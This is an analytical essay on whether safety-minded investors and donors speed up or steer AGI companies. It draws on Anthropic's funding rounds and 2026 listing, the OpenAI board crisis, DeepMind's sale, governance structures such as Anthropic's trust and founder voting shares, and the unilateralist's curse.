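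Suppose a donor had put $60 million into Anthropic's first round. The donor would have added $6 million to the round if other investors would otherwise have supplied 90% of that sum, or $30 million if they would have supplied half. If Anthropic spent the whole round in the eleven months before the second, it spent about $11 million a month. At that rate, $6 million would have paid for about two weeks of work and $30 million for nearly three months.

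That doesn't mean AGI would come three months sooner, because Anthropic was one of several firms working on it, and money that helps a smaller firm catch up may not advance the frontier until the firm reaches it. The donor's effect could also be much larger than the averages suggest. Training a competitive model takes a minimum amount of computing power, and a start-up that falls just short of that might lose its best researchers or never get going. An early investment therefore has a good chance of changing very little and some chance of deciding whether a new AGI firm exists.

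### Displacing "money that doesn't care"

Tallinn invested in AI companies because he considered the technology a threat. He told Semafor, in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, that his philosophy was "to displace money that doesn't care". From the start, he was glad that Anthropic focused on safety but also thought of it as "proliferation", since another competitor might speed up the field.

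He has since told critics that AI would not have developed much more slowly without him. He says that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that Anthropic would most likely have had venture capital from the start, perhaps on better terms. He thinks its founders preferred investors like him because they didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to heavily influence their early strategy.

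If Tallinn is right, his money neither created Anthropic nor sped it up. He then bears little blame for adding to the race, but he also gets no credit for the existence of a company that he told Semafor was far more safety-conscious than the other labs he had seen. Investing still made him a shareholder, which might have given him some influence, and earned him profits that he could donate. If he is wrong, his money helped create Anthropic and release its models sooner, and he shares responsibility for both the company's greater caution and the competition it added.

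Some evidence supports him. Venture capitalists were funding similar companies by the time of Anthropic's second round. Cohere, a Canadian start-up building language models, raised $125 million in February 2022, and Adept, co-founded by a former OpenAI vice-president, raised $65 million that April. Anthropic's founders had led some of the best-known work at OpenAI and could probably have raised at least as much as Adept. By the time Semafor interviewed Tallinn in 2023, Google had put $300 million into Anthropic.

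This evidence is better for 2022 than for the spring of 2021, and it doesn't cover sums as large as FTX's investment, which was about four times the size of Cohere's round. Google also invested after Anthropic had spent two years building a team and a model, partly with FTX's money, so its investment doesn't show what it would have paid for a company that had neither. Venture capitalists would probably have given Anthropic enough to start, but it is much less certain that they would have provided $704 million within a year of the first round.

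Tallinn's argument also depends on who counts as "others". If three donors each put up a third of a funding round, and any two would cover for the third, each can truthfully say that the firm would have raised the full sum without them. But if all three refused, the firm might have to wait a year. A large part of Anthropic's early money came from people who took the dangers of AI seriously, including Bankman-Fried. If these investors had all agreed to stay out, Anthropic's funding would have fallen by much more than the sum of the reductions from each staying out alone.

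There is a further difficulty even if displacement works perfectly. A venture capitalist whom Tallinn crowds out of Anthropic still has the money and may put it into another AI company. The additional money for all AGI firms together is then

*I* × (1 − *s*) + *I* × *s* × *r*

where *I* is the investment, *s* is the share that others would have supplied, and *r* is the fraction of the displaced money that goes to other AGI firms. Take $60 million again, with *s* at 90% and *r* at 20%. Anthropic gets an extra $6 million, but its rivals get an extra $10.8 million, so the field gets $16.8 million in all. If the donor chose Anthropic because it was the most careful firm, nearly two-thirds of the extra money has gone to the firms that the donor avoided.

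Tallinn thought, though he wasn't sure, that being able to point to investors concerned about safety might have helped founders recruit at first. If so, his investment could also have sped Anthropic up in a way that the same amount from a venture capitalist would not have. In 2021, when few people knew how to train large language models, a handful of recruits could have mattered more than several million dollars.

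Tallinn is probably right that Anthropic would have existed without his investment, but he has less reason to think that it would have grown as fast. On the available evidence, an investor in the first two rounds should assume that some of the money was money Anthropic would not otherwise have raised.

### Ten thousand dollars of listed shares

A small investor at the 2026 listing was far easier to replace. Hindustan Times reported orders for nearly seven times the number of shares on offer, and Anthropic's bankers warned that some buyers would get fewer than they expected. If someone had decided not to buy $10,000 of shares, another buyer would almost certainly have taken them.

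Strong demand did help Anthropic raise more. It had planned to sell 801.4 million new shares at $70 to $78, but sold 956.4 million at $83, before the banks used their option to buy more. The planned sale would have raised about $59 billion at the middle of the original price range, while the actual sale raised $79 billion. Orders totaled more than $400 billion, so the extra $20 billion averages about five cents per dollar ordered, or $500 for a $10,000 order. One more order at the end probably added much less, since Anthropic was already turning buyers away.

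Suppose instead that the investor buys $10,000 of shares on the stock exchange a week later. None of the money goes to Anthropic. On the generous assumption that the purchase permanently raises the company's total market value by the full $10,000, Anthropic will collect an extra $800 if it later sells new shares worth about 8% of its value, as it did in November 2026. The real figure is probably far lower, because professional investors who think the shares are now slightly too expensive will sell some of theirs.

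Even if all $10,000 were additional, it would hardly matter to a company of this size. Anthropic has to pay about $70.7 billion under its existing contracts in the twelve months from 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK, so $10,000 would cover less than five seconds of those payments.

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz advised readers worried about AI not to invest in an AI company that "could plausibly be funding constrained", arguing that their money would increase its funding and ambition and so accelerate AI. He made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft because he thought they had so much cash that their share prices had little or no effect on how much they could spend.

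Anthropic is hard to classify under this rule. At the end of September 2026, before the listing, it had $95.6 billion in cash and another $36.3 billion in short-term investments. It said it could meet its needs for at least a year. But it has committed to paying about $900.9 billion over the coming decades, nearly all of it for computing, including $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. An Associated Press report, WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, concluded that it had ample cash for now but would probably run through it quickly without raising more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that it had spent very little of the money it had raised so far, but expects it to need even more computing power than it has already ordered.

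Anthropic has enough money today but could easily run short, so a cautious reader of Mowshowitz's rule would not buy its shares. That is good advice for a large investor in a private round. But the rule doesn't account for how small the harm is when someone puts $10,000 into a listed company. A purchase that eventually gives Anthropic an extra $50 does speed up AI in principle, but the investor could probably offset that with a modest donation to safety research.

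If investors lost interest in AI and Anthropic had trouble raising the money for its contracts, other buyers would supply a smaller share of the money it sought. A wealthy donor who invested could then once again decide how fast the company grew.

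## Whether investors can steer a firm toward safety

An investor whose money speeds up an AGI firm might still reduce risk overall by making the firm more careful. The commenter who suggested this in 2012 credited the idea to Shane Legg, but Legg's proposal was more ambitious than having a shareholder give good advice.

### Legg's "AGI VC company"

Legg described his plan in a blog post in 2009, a year before he co-founded DeepMind. A LessWrong user later copied the main passage in *2009 shane legg funding safe agi*. Legg had the impression that SI thought AGI was so dangerous that only a single, centrally coordinated project should pursue it, working toward a provably correct design. He called this "betting on one horse" and expected it to fail.

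He preferred a parent organisation that would act as "a kind of AGI VC company" (VC, or venture capital, is money invested in young companies in return for shares). The parent would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and take on new ones with new ideas. In the background, it would develop general ideas about safety. Once a team started to make serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

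This plan is attractive because nobody has to guess in advance which design will work. But the parent has to notice serious progress in time and still have power over the team when that happens. A funder can easily control a struggling team by threatening to drop it, but a team that seems close to AGI can find money elsewhere. This power can shift quickly. An investor with $60 million could have supplied nearly half of Anthropic's first funding round, but less than a thousandth of what it raised in November 2026. Unless early investors obtain lasting rights, they lose power as the firm becomes more dangerous.

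Legg's parent organisation would also have run its own safety programme and decided which teams survived. The commenter had in mind individuals with a stake in a company that someone else ran.

### What an investor needs

An investor can influence a firm in several ways.

| Means | What the investor needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Voting shares, and enough allies to win | The firm sells shares without votes, or gives insiders extra votes |
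| Board seat | The right to choose a director, and colleagues whom that director can persuade | The other directors outvote this one, or the right to the seat runs out |
| Contract terms | A promise precise enough for a court to enforce, and the will to sue | The wording is vague, or the investor acts too late |
| Access to founders | The founders' trust, and sound advice | The founders listen politely and do something else |
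| Threat of exit | Money or services that the firm can't easily replace | Another investor steps in |

A donor who has some of these rights may still change nothing. Good evidence of influence would be a case in which the firm planned to do one thing, the investor asked for another, and the firm changed course at some cost to itself, for example by delaying a profitable model. The evidence would also have to rule out other causes, since regulators, employees and newspapers also pressure firms. Board minutes and private letters could show whether the investor caused the change, but companies rarely publish them. Outsiders can usually see only what rights an investor had and what the firm did.

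### DeepMind

Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board, according to Semafor. He invested more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups. Elon Musk also invested in DeepMind. He said in 2014 that he had put money into AI companies to keep an eye on the technology, not to make a profit.

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for a reported £400 million, the investors sold their shares and gave up the votes that came with them. Any influence after that had to come from the terms of the sale. Google reportedly agreed to create an ethics board to oversee DeepMind's technology and to keep that technology out of military and surveillance work.

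Published accounts mostly credit DeepMind's founders with these terms. The founders were in a good position to ask for them, because Google was paying for a team of researchers who could have gone elsewhere. Tallinn may have encouraged them, and having a director who shared their worries probably made the terms easier to propose, but that is a guess.

The terms achieved little that outsiders could see. Google and DeepMind wouldn't say who was on the ethics board. DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for a separate legal structure, because they didn't think one corporation should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, as The Wall Street Journal reported in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other big AI lab. In February 2025, it deleted from its AI principles a promise not to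 build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms.

Google is the kind of parent company Legg described, at least in its legal powers, because it owns DeepMind outright and could order it to put safety first. But Google also has a search business to defend and shareholders of its own. Early investors who sell a company give up the power to decide how careful it should be, and a promise from the buyer is hard to enforce if its terms are secret and nobody outside can sue over them.

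Musk's stake in DeepMind may even have made the race worse. He co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly because he didn't trust Google with AGI. Watching DeepMind from the inside may have helped alarm him into starting a second AGI firm.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity, so its first backers received no shares. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, promised it $30 million over three years. In return, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

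While Karnofsky was a director, until 2021, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, accepted $1 billion from Microsoft and began to sell access to its language models. He may have improved some of these decisions in ways that nobody has described. But Dario Amodei and several colleagues left at the end of 2020 to start Anthropic, in part because they thought OpenAI wasn't focused enough on safety, according to people who spoke to Semafor. If those people were right, three years of donor money and a board seat had not made OpenAI careful enough to satisfy some of its own senior researchers.

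The board faced its greatest test after Karnofsky had left. OpenAI's charity still had full legal control over the for-profit arm, and most of its directors, including former Open Philanthropy employee Helen Toner, held no shares. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire them. Within five days, Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

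Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it supplied the computers OpenAI ran on and offered jobs to anyone who left. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. The directors had all the formal authority they needed, but couldn't use it without losing the staff who made the company worth controlling. A donor with a single board seat would have had even less power.

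Lawyers whom OpenAI hired to review the episode concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and weren't acting on worries about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. Toner later said that Altman had, among other things, misinformed the board about the company's safety processes. On her account, safety was involved, because directors can't oversee it without accurate information. The episode is often described as a safety-minded board's failed attempt to slow AI down, but that goes beyond the evidence. It shows how little a board can do against its chief executive and staff, but not how OpenAI would have responded to an open demand to delay a dangerous model.

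Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had broken its promise to remain a non-profit. He had given it less than $45 million, by OpenAI's count, and left its board in 2018. He asked for up to $134 billion and for the removal of Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had himself proposed a for-profit structure if he could keep control, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

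In May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, while OpenAI said someone so close to it should have known much earlier. He said he would appeal. The part of the case about whether OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law was still undecided, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

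The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its donors. OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk had given without conditions, so even a donor who sued in time would have had to prove that an enforceable promise existed. Future donors could put their conditions in writing. They would also have to sue at the first clear breach, which may look minor at the time and may come years before the firm has a dangerous model. Musk's lawsuit was also a poor test of whether donors can hold a firm to its promises, because he was running a competing AI company when he sued.

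State officials achieved more than either donor. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the charity's control of the business. It dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have legal power over charities. Under the restructuring completed that October, the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the company and chooses its directors. SFist valued that stake at $130 billion at the time. A Foundation committee can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe.

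Former employees, charities and Musk had campaigned against the original plan, and they may have persuaded the attorneys general to examine it more closely. But the officials' threat worked because charity law gave them authority over OpenAI's assets that its donors lacked. A donor who wants to protect a firm's mission might therefore do more by paying lawyers to inform regulators than by investing in the firm.

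### Anthropic

Anthropic's first investors started from a better position, because its founders shared many of their fears. Tallinn led the first round but didn't take a board seat himself. He wanted it to go to someone he trusted, and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the 2012 post.

Muehlhauser got the seat, and Vox reported in 2023 that he was one of four directors and represented the first-round investors. He left in 2024, and the seat's later history shows how an investor's right to a board seat can expire. Under a plan Anthropic announced in 2023, control of the seat would pass to a new body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, when the company reached certain dates and fundraising totals.

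The trust can choose and remove most of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees own no shares in the company, so they don't get richer when the share price rises, and they pick their own successors without a veto by Anthropic's executives. An investor whose main worry is the profit motive could find it worthwhile to give up a board seat in exchange for such a body, but would no longer be able to tell anyone on the board what to do.

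Trust-appointed directors became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined, according to Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics. But the trust's commitment to safety depends on who the trustees are. Paul Christiano, the only original trustee whose main work was AI alignment, left in 2024 to join a US government institute. After reading Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz wrote that the trust still looked like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

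At its listing, Anthropic added a second layer of control. Its seven co-founders own Founder LLC, which holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Ordinary shareholders have the other 49.9%. That 50.1% stays fixed no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues or how many of their own the founders sell. Amodei owned only about 2% of the company before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

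Founder LLC decides by majority, so any four of the seven founders control its 50.1% of the votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. A tenth of the ordinary shares would cost on the order of $100 billion and carry about 5% of the votes. Anyone who wants to win a vote needs the support of four founders, whether they own all the ordinary shares or none. Anthropic told buyers that they can't change the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

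Google and Amazon, Anthropic's largest corporate investors, hold shares without votes, according to Mowshowitz. They still have leverage that a charitable donor lacks, because Anthropic depends on them for computing. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic has agreed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion for cloud services.

These arrangements also protect whatever caution Anthropic has. Without them, a hedge fund could buy shares, campaign to replace the directors with people who would cut safety spending, and sell at a profit. Anthropic said in its prospectus that the structure would make hostile takeovers and attempts to remove directors harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. It also warned that its leaders might make decisions that hurt the share price, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control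 AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. An investor who trusts the founders may welcome this, but has to keep trusting them for as long as they stay. The founders can also overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees support them, according to Mowshowitz.

Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise before any of this was complete. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had pledged to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Under a new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

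In 2023, a safety-minded investor might have counted on a commitment like the old pledge. It was a company policy, not a contract with shareholders, and Anthropic's board could change it after consulting the trust. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority seven weeks after the change, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic still wasn't willing to slow down alone when it filed to go public that autumn. The trustees may agree with the new policy, or they may not think it's their job to overrule management on such matters. Either way, shareholders had no vote that could have brought the pledge back.

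### Tallinn's verdict

Tallinn had given up on steering firms by 2023. "Plan A failed", he told Semafor, after Anthropic and other companies he had funded declined to sign that year's open letter calling for a pause. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, organised the letter. He complained that people in the industry worried in private but avoided any public step that would deal with the problem. He also thought the leading companies were moving so fast that even the conscientious ones could no longer keep AI under control. He now wanted governments to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model.

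Refusing to sign a letter is weak evidence on its own. Anthropic said its policy was not to sign petitions, and a firm can ignore a public appeal and still take an investor's private advice. Tallinn also told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but had waited because of safety concerns. This is the kind of delay an investor hopes to bring about, but Tallinn didn't claim to have caused it, and Anthropic's founders had their own reasons to wait.

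His experience with OpenAI also suggests that he may not have needed to invest at all. He met regularly with Amodei and others there and offered to pay for safety research, but gave OpenAI no money. Founders who took his fears seriously were willing to talk to him anyway. A stake might still have given him better information and more frequent meetings, but a donor without Tallinn's reputation shouldn't expect the same access from buying shares.

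Some private influence has surely gone unrecorded. Tallinn wouldn't say what he and Amodei discussed when Anthropic was starting, and an investor who persuades a founder in private has good reason to keep quiet about it. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's early donors came out because Musk's lawsuit forced both sides to hand over private messages and even Brockman's journals. Anthropic could keep its directors' discussions private, though it had to publish its voting rules to list its shares.

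The public record of these three firms shows no clear case of a safety-minded outside investor or donor getting a firm to make a costly decision it would otherwise have avoided. In several cases, such people had a board seat, a promise or a legal claim, and the firm went ahead anyway. The real record is probably somewhat better, because successes are easier to keep private than quarrels, but donors have no evidence that would justify relying on that.

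### Choosing a firm instead of steering it

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, is much more hopeful about what a safety-minded firm can do. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he argued that most AI developers don't secretly wish to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks and others don't mind taking them. If Anthropic withdrew from the race, he said, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to hire people. He accepts that AI progress would slow a little if everyone who shared his fears stopped working on capabilities, but thinks the world would be worse off overall.

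He argues that a firm with some of the best models can then help in three ways. It can find low-cost protective measures and make them practical, so that rivals are more likely to copy them. It can join the kind of "Race to the Top" that Amodei described, which may push rivals to develop their own measures. And it can tell the public how powerful models behave in testing and in use, whatever its competitors do.

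Karnofsky's favourite comparison is with the campaigns Open Philanthropy funded to get food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. The promise was cheap, a few protesters were bad publicity, and once some companies had agreed, many others followed. He guessed that about half of the companies, perhaps more, had kept their promise. AI companies might adopt cheap safety measures in the same way, even if nobody could make them accept expensive ones.

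But the egg campaigners didn't need to own the supermarkets. They worked out what to ask for and applied pressure from outside, which donors to an AI charity could also do. Karnofsky would presumably reply that someone has to develop the safety measures first, which requires access to the most capable models. That is a reason for a careful firm to exist and for safety researchers to work there, but an ordinary shareholder would still have no more power over what the firm does.

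Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that nobody should regard him as neutral. He had once doubted that a firm could both stay competitive and put safety first. By 2025 he thought Anthropic was doing both, but warned that this might not last. He also said that no company could reduce the risk to a low level without government policy.

Some evidence suggests that firms copy one another. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. All three set out which dangerous capabilities the company would test for and what it would do if it found them. Anthropic's example probably helped, but it wasn't the only cause. An outside research group, now called METR, had developed the idea, and the British government asked leading AI companies to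 publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023.

Firms have also followed one another in loosening safety commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic made its willingness to pause depend on how far ahead it was. This fits Karnofsky's theory, which is about cheap measures. Testing a model and publishing the results costs a rich company little, so rivals copied it. If a company stops work while others carry on, it could lose its lead, and neither company has kept an unconditional promise to stop.

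An investor's best opportunity to influence a firm's safety comes at the very start. Tallinn had far more influence over Anthropic in 2021, when he could decide whether to back the founders and argue over who should join the board, than any later shareholder has had. A donor who hopes to follow his example has to find founders who would be careful without supervision, and write into the first contract any terms that must survive the founders' departure or a sale of the firm. The donor also has to accept that the firm may be most careful where caution requires the least sacrifice.

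## Endorsement, conflicts of interest and the most optimistic investor

An early investor's reputation may be worth more to a firm than their money. The EA Forum's entry on Anthropic lists the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among the company's first-round investors, alongside Tallinn and Moskovitz. Even if venture capitalists would have supplied all the money Tallinn and Moskovitz invested, they couldn't have offered the same reputation for worrying about AI.

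### What a stake tells other people

A researcher considering joining a new AI company can't know how careful its founders will be in five years, but can see who has backed them. Suppose the researcher thinks the founders are as likely to be careless as careful. If safety donors back 80% of careful firms and 20% of careless ones, learning that a safety donor has invested in the company should raise the researcher's confidence that the founders will be careful from 50% to 80%.

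But Tallinn invested to displace money from people who cared less about safety, and that reason applies to careless firms as well as careful ones. If a donor would back both equally often, the stake isn't evidence about the founders, and the researcher's confidence should stay at 50%. A researcher who doesn't know the donor's reasons may join because they mistake the investment for an endorsement.

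Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round. He didn't want to signal that starting another AI company was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. Anthropic had invited several people from the AI risk community, and he suspected it did so to gain their implicit endorsement.

Dai also considered a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted such people to hold it to account. But as he remembers the terms, he would have invested through a company that pooled people's money, and its manager, who wasn't known for worrying about AI, would have held all the votes. Anthropic said that start-ups often do this. Dai accepted that, but pointed out that some start-ups let these investors direct their own votes.

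Tallinn later wrote that the risk of signalling approval "definitely gave me a pause, too". He discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI before investing. When he tries to imagine a world in which he declined, he doesn't find it obviously better, though he grants that the difference may come later.

Tallinn also called the criticism fair from the standpoint of functional decision theory. Roughly, under this theory, people should choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. Tallinn meant that he should judge his whole policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety, not just a single purchase. He noticed that Moskovitz followed a similar policy. Dai didn't want this support, saying he had relied on common sense and ordinary game theory. He suspects that human decisions are too loosely connected for functional decision theory to apply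 to them. Tallinn's point doesn't depend on the theory, because donors who know one another can agree on a policy, as the donors in Anthropic's first round could have done.

One commenter told Dai that he could have invested while saying publicly that he didn't endorse the company. Another replied that much of Anthropic's early talent had joined because safety people seemed to approve of it, and that companies tend to shut critical investors out of later rounds. Tallinn's example partly supports the first commenter. In 2023, while he was an investor, he told Semafor that Anthropic was dealing with "dangerous stuff and I'm not sure if they should be". But the company was two years old by then, and anyone his doubts might have deterred in 2021 had already decided whether to join.

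Dai's refusal didn't warn anyone in 2021 either, because he seems to have first mentioned it in 2023. He had formed his view of Dario Amodei's ideas about safety partly from a private document, and thought it would be bad manners to discuss them in public. Companies announce their investors but not the people who declined, so recruits and other donors saw the names of those with the most favourable view of Anthropic and couldn't count the rest. Regulators can demand documents from a firm, so a famous investor probably influences them less.

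### When one yes is enough

The same selection can decide whether a firm exists at all. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone. The most optimistic person will take it, and that person has probably overestimated its value. Auctions have a similar problem. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

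Imagine a group of donors who are each rich enough to seed a new AGI firm and want only to do good. Each of them estimates the firm's true value to the world, *V*, with an independent error. The errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a donor invests if the estimate comes out above zero. If *V* is −1, the firm is harmful, and a donor will invest only after making an error greater than +1. The probability of that is *p* = 1 − *F*(1), or about 16%, where *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors. With *N* donors, the probability that at least one invests is

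*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

| Number of donors | Chance that the harmful firm gets its money if one donor is enough | Chance if the donors obey a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 9 | 79% | 0.7% |

Each of these donors is unbiased and has an 84% chance of judging the firm correctly. The outcome depends on their highest estimate, not their average. As more donors join, the average gets more accurate, but the highest estimate tends to get further from the truth.

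Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They describe several ways to do this. One is for the donors to share their evidence and arguments before anyone invests. This may end the disagreement, though people often still disagree after hearing the same facts.

Donors who can't talk to one another can correct their own estimates by asking, before they invest, what the firm is likely to be worth if nobody else is willing to fund it. In that case, all the others have reached a lower estimate, so the donor's own is probably too high. If the true values of possible firms also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best rule is for each donor to invest only when their estimate is above 0.54 if there are two donors, or above 1 if there are four. Four donors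 who follow this rule will fund the harmful firm about 9% of the time, compared with 50% if they act on their first estimates. They will still fund an equally beneficial firm, with *V* at +1, about 94% of the time.

The donors can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do, for example by holding a vote. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they had discussed the dangers together, and they kept to this until the Asilomar conference in February 1975. If a vote isn't possible, a donor can guess the result and act on it.

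It matters who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the only reason some people cannot act is that they decided long ago that the project was a bad idea and never prepared for it. A donor who had avoided AI start-ups because they seemed dangerous might not have been invited to invest in Anthropic in 2021, and a vote among those invited would then have left that donor out.

Anthropic's first round fits the model only loosely, because it took several investors to fill it. If the harmful firm in the example needs any two of the five donors to invest, its chance of being funded falls from 58% to 18%. The donors' errors also weren't independent, since many of them knew each other and had read the same arguments. This correlation makes it less likely that a lone optimist will invest when everyone else is right to refuse, but it also means that a vote can't correct a mistake they all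 share.

If profit-seeking investors would have funded Anthropic anyway, as Tallinn believes, the most optimistic safety donor didn't decide whether the company existed, but that donor's optimism still determined whose name was on the list of investors. The curse matters most for firms that only safety donors would fund, which are also the firms whose existence those donors can most fairly claim credit for.

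The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have often done good. It cites Bostrom and colleagues, who themselves doubt that their principle would have had good results if everyone had followed it in the past. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of the people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They also think that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful correction. AI investors can't use that second reply to justify acting alone, because Silicon Valley rewards people who back a company that others have turned down.

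### When one no is enough

A donor who refuses to help can't assume that caution is safe. If a project needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic person decides whether it goes ahead, and the same formula applies with the sign reversed. Five people who can each veto a project with a true value of +1 will stop it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite the permanent members of the UN Security Council, any one of which can block a resolution that the other four support. The principle of conformity therefore implies that a pessimist should doubt a lone no as much as an optimist should doubt a lone yes.

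Dai's refusal didn't stop Anthropic, which found the money elsewhere. A large grant-maker's refusal can come much closer to a veto. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has conceded that it holds "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* A charity it turns down may not find another funder for the same work. If the grant-maker's main donors also own part of an AGI firm, it could reject good work because of a conflict of interest, not only by honest mistake.

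### How shares can bias grants

Suppose a donor owns $500 million of shares in an AGI firm and has promised them all to charity. A group that campaigns for a pause in AI development asks for $1 million. The donor thinks the group has a 1% chance of getting a law passed that would cut the firm's value by 40%. The expected loss on the shares is 1% of $200 million, or $2 million, so supporting the group has an expected cost of $3 million, including the grant. If the shares rise to $7 billion, the expected loss rises to $28 million.

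A donor who thinks a pause would greatly reduce the risk of extinction should still accept losing $28 million, which is small by comparison. But a donor with so much at stake may start to find the arguments against a pause more convincing than they are. Promising the money to charity doesn't remove this temptation, since a generous person also prefers having more to give. Friendships with the firm's staff can have the same effect on a donor who owns no shares. Another reason Dai gave for not investing was that he didn't want to become biased in Anthropic's favour in what he thought and said.

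He had no shares when someone later asked whether he regretted missing a 350-fold return. He said no, partly because he struggled to find people he could fund without fearing they would do more harm than good. Even MIRI's campaign to stop AI worried him, because he thought MIRI was too confident about one kind of danger and the campaign might cause a backlash. So even someone with no financial interest in Anthropic can hesitate to fund a campaign against AGI firms.

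### What funders do about it

Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) but lets other people choose its grants. They estimate how much good each further dollar would do for each applicant, and SFF combines their estimates. This makes it harder for Tallinn to favour companies he has invested in, though he presumably keeps a veto, and the people choosing may share his sympathies. SFF's grants grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn has said that about half of his giving doesn't appear on SFF's list, so outsiders can't use the list to check it.

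Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, transferred their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, according to KSL. They haven't named the nonprofit. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November and later estimated it at up to 0.8% of the company, which would have been worth more than $7 billion in May 2026. The transfer addresses the worry that they might protect Anthropic to get richer, but the temptation in the example above remains because a higher share price still gives the nonprofit more to spend.

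METR, a charity that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It told Transformer that it also refuses donations from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it has been stricter. That rule, as METR stated it, would not automatically cover an ordinary Anthropic engineer. This gap could matter now that Anthropic's employees have so much to give away. Holden Karnofsky has noted that they could become a major source of donations for the charities that might review Anthropic's safety claims.

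In September 2026, the newsletter writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR depended on Anthropic's success because Moskovitz's Anthropic shares helped finance the foundations that support METR. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in a foundation and brought him "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not gone to Coefficient. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* includes both replies but no check of whether the allegation was true.

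Bass's claim about dependence looks exaggerated. METR had announced $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months. Moskovitz and Tuna's main foundation, Good Ventures, had reported $10.1 billion in assets, enough to fund METR at that rate for about seventy years. Most of that wealth comes from Facebook, so METR would probably survive a collapse in Anthropic's share price. But the people who fund an evaluator may still be reluctant to see it damage a company they partly own, even if they could easily afford the loss.

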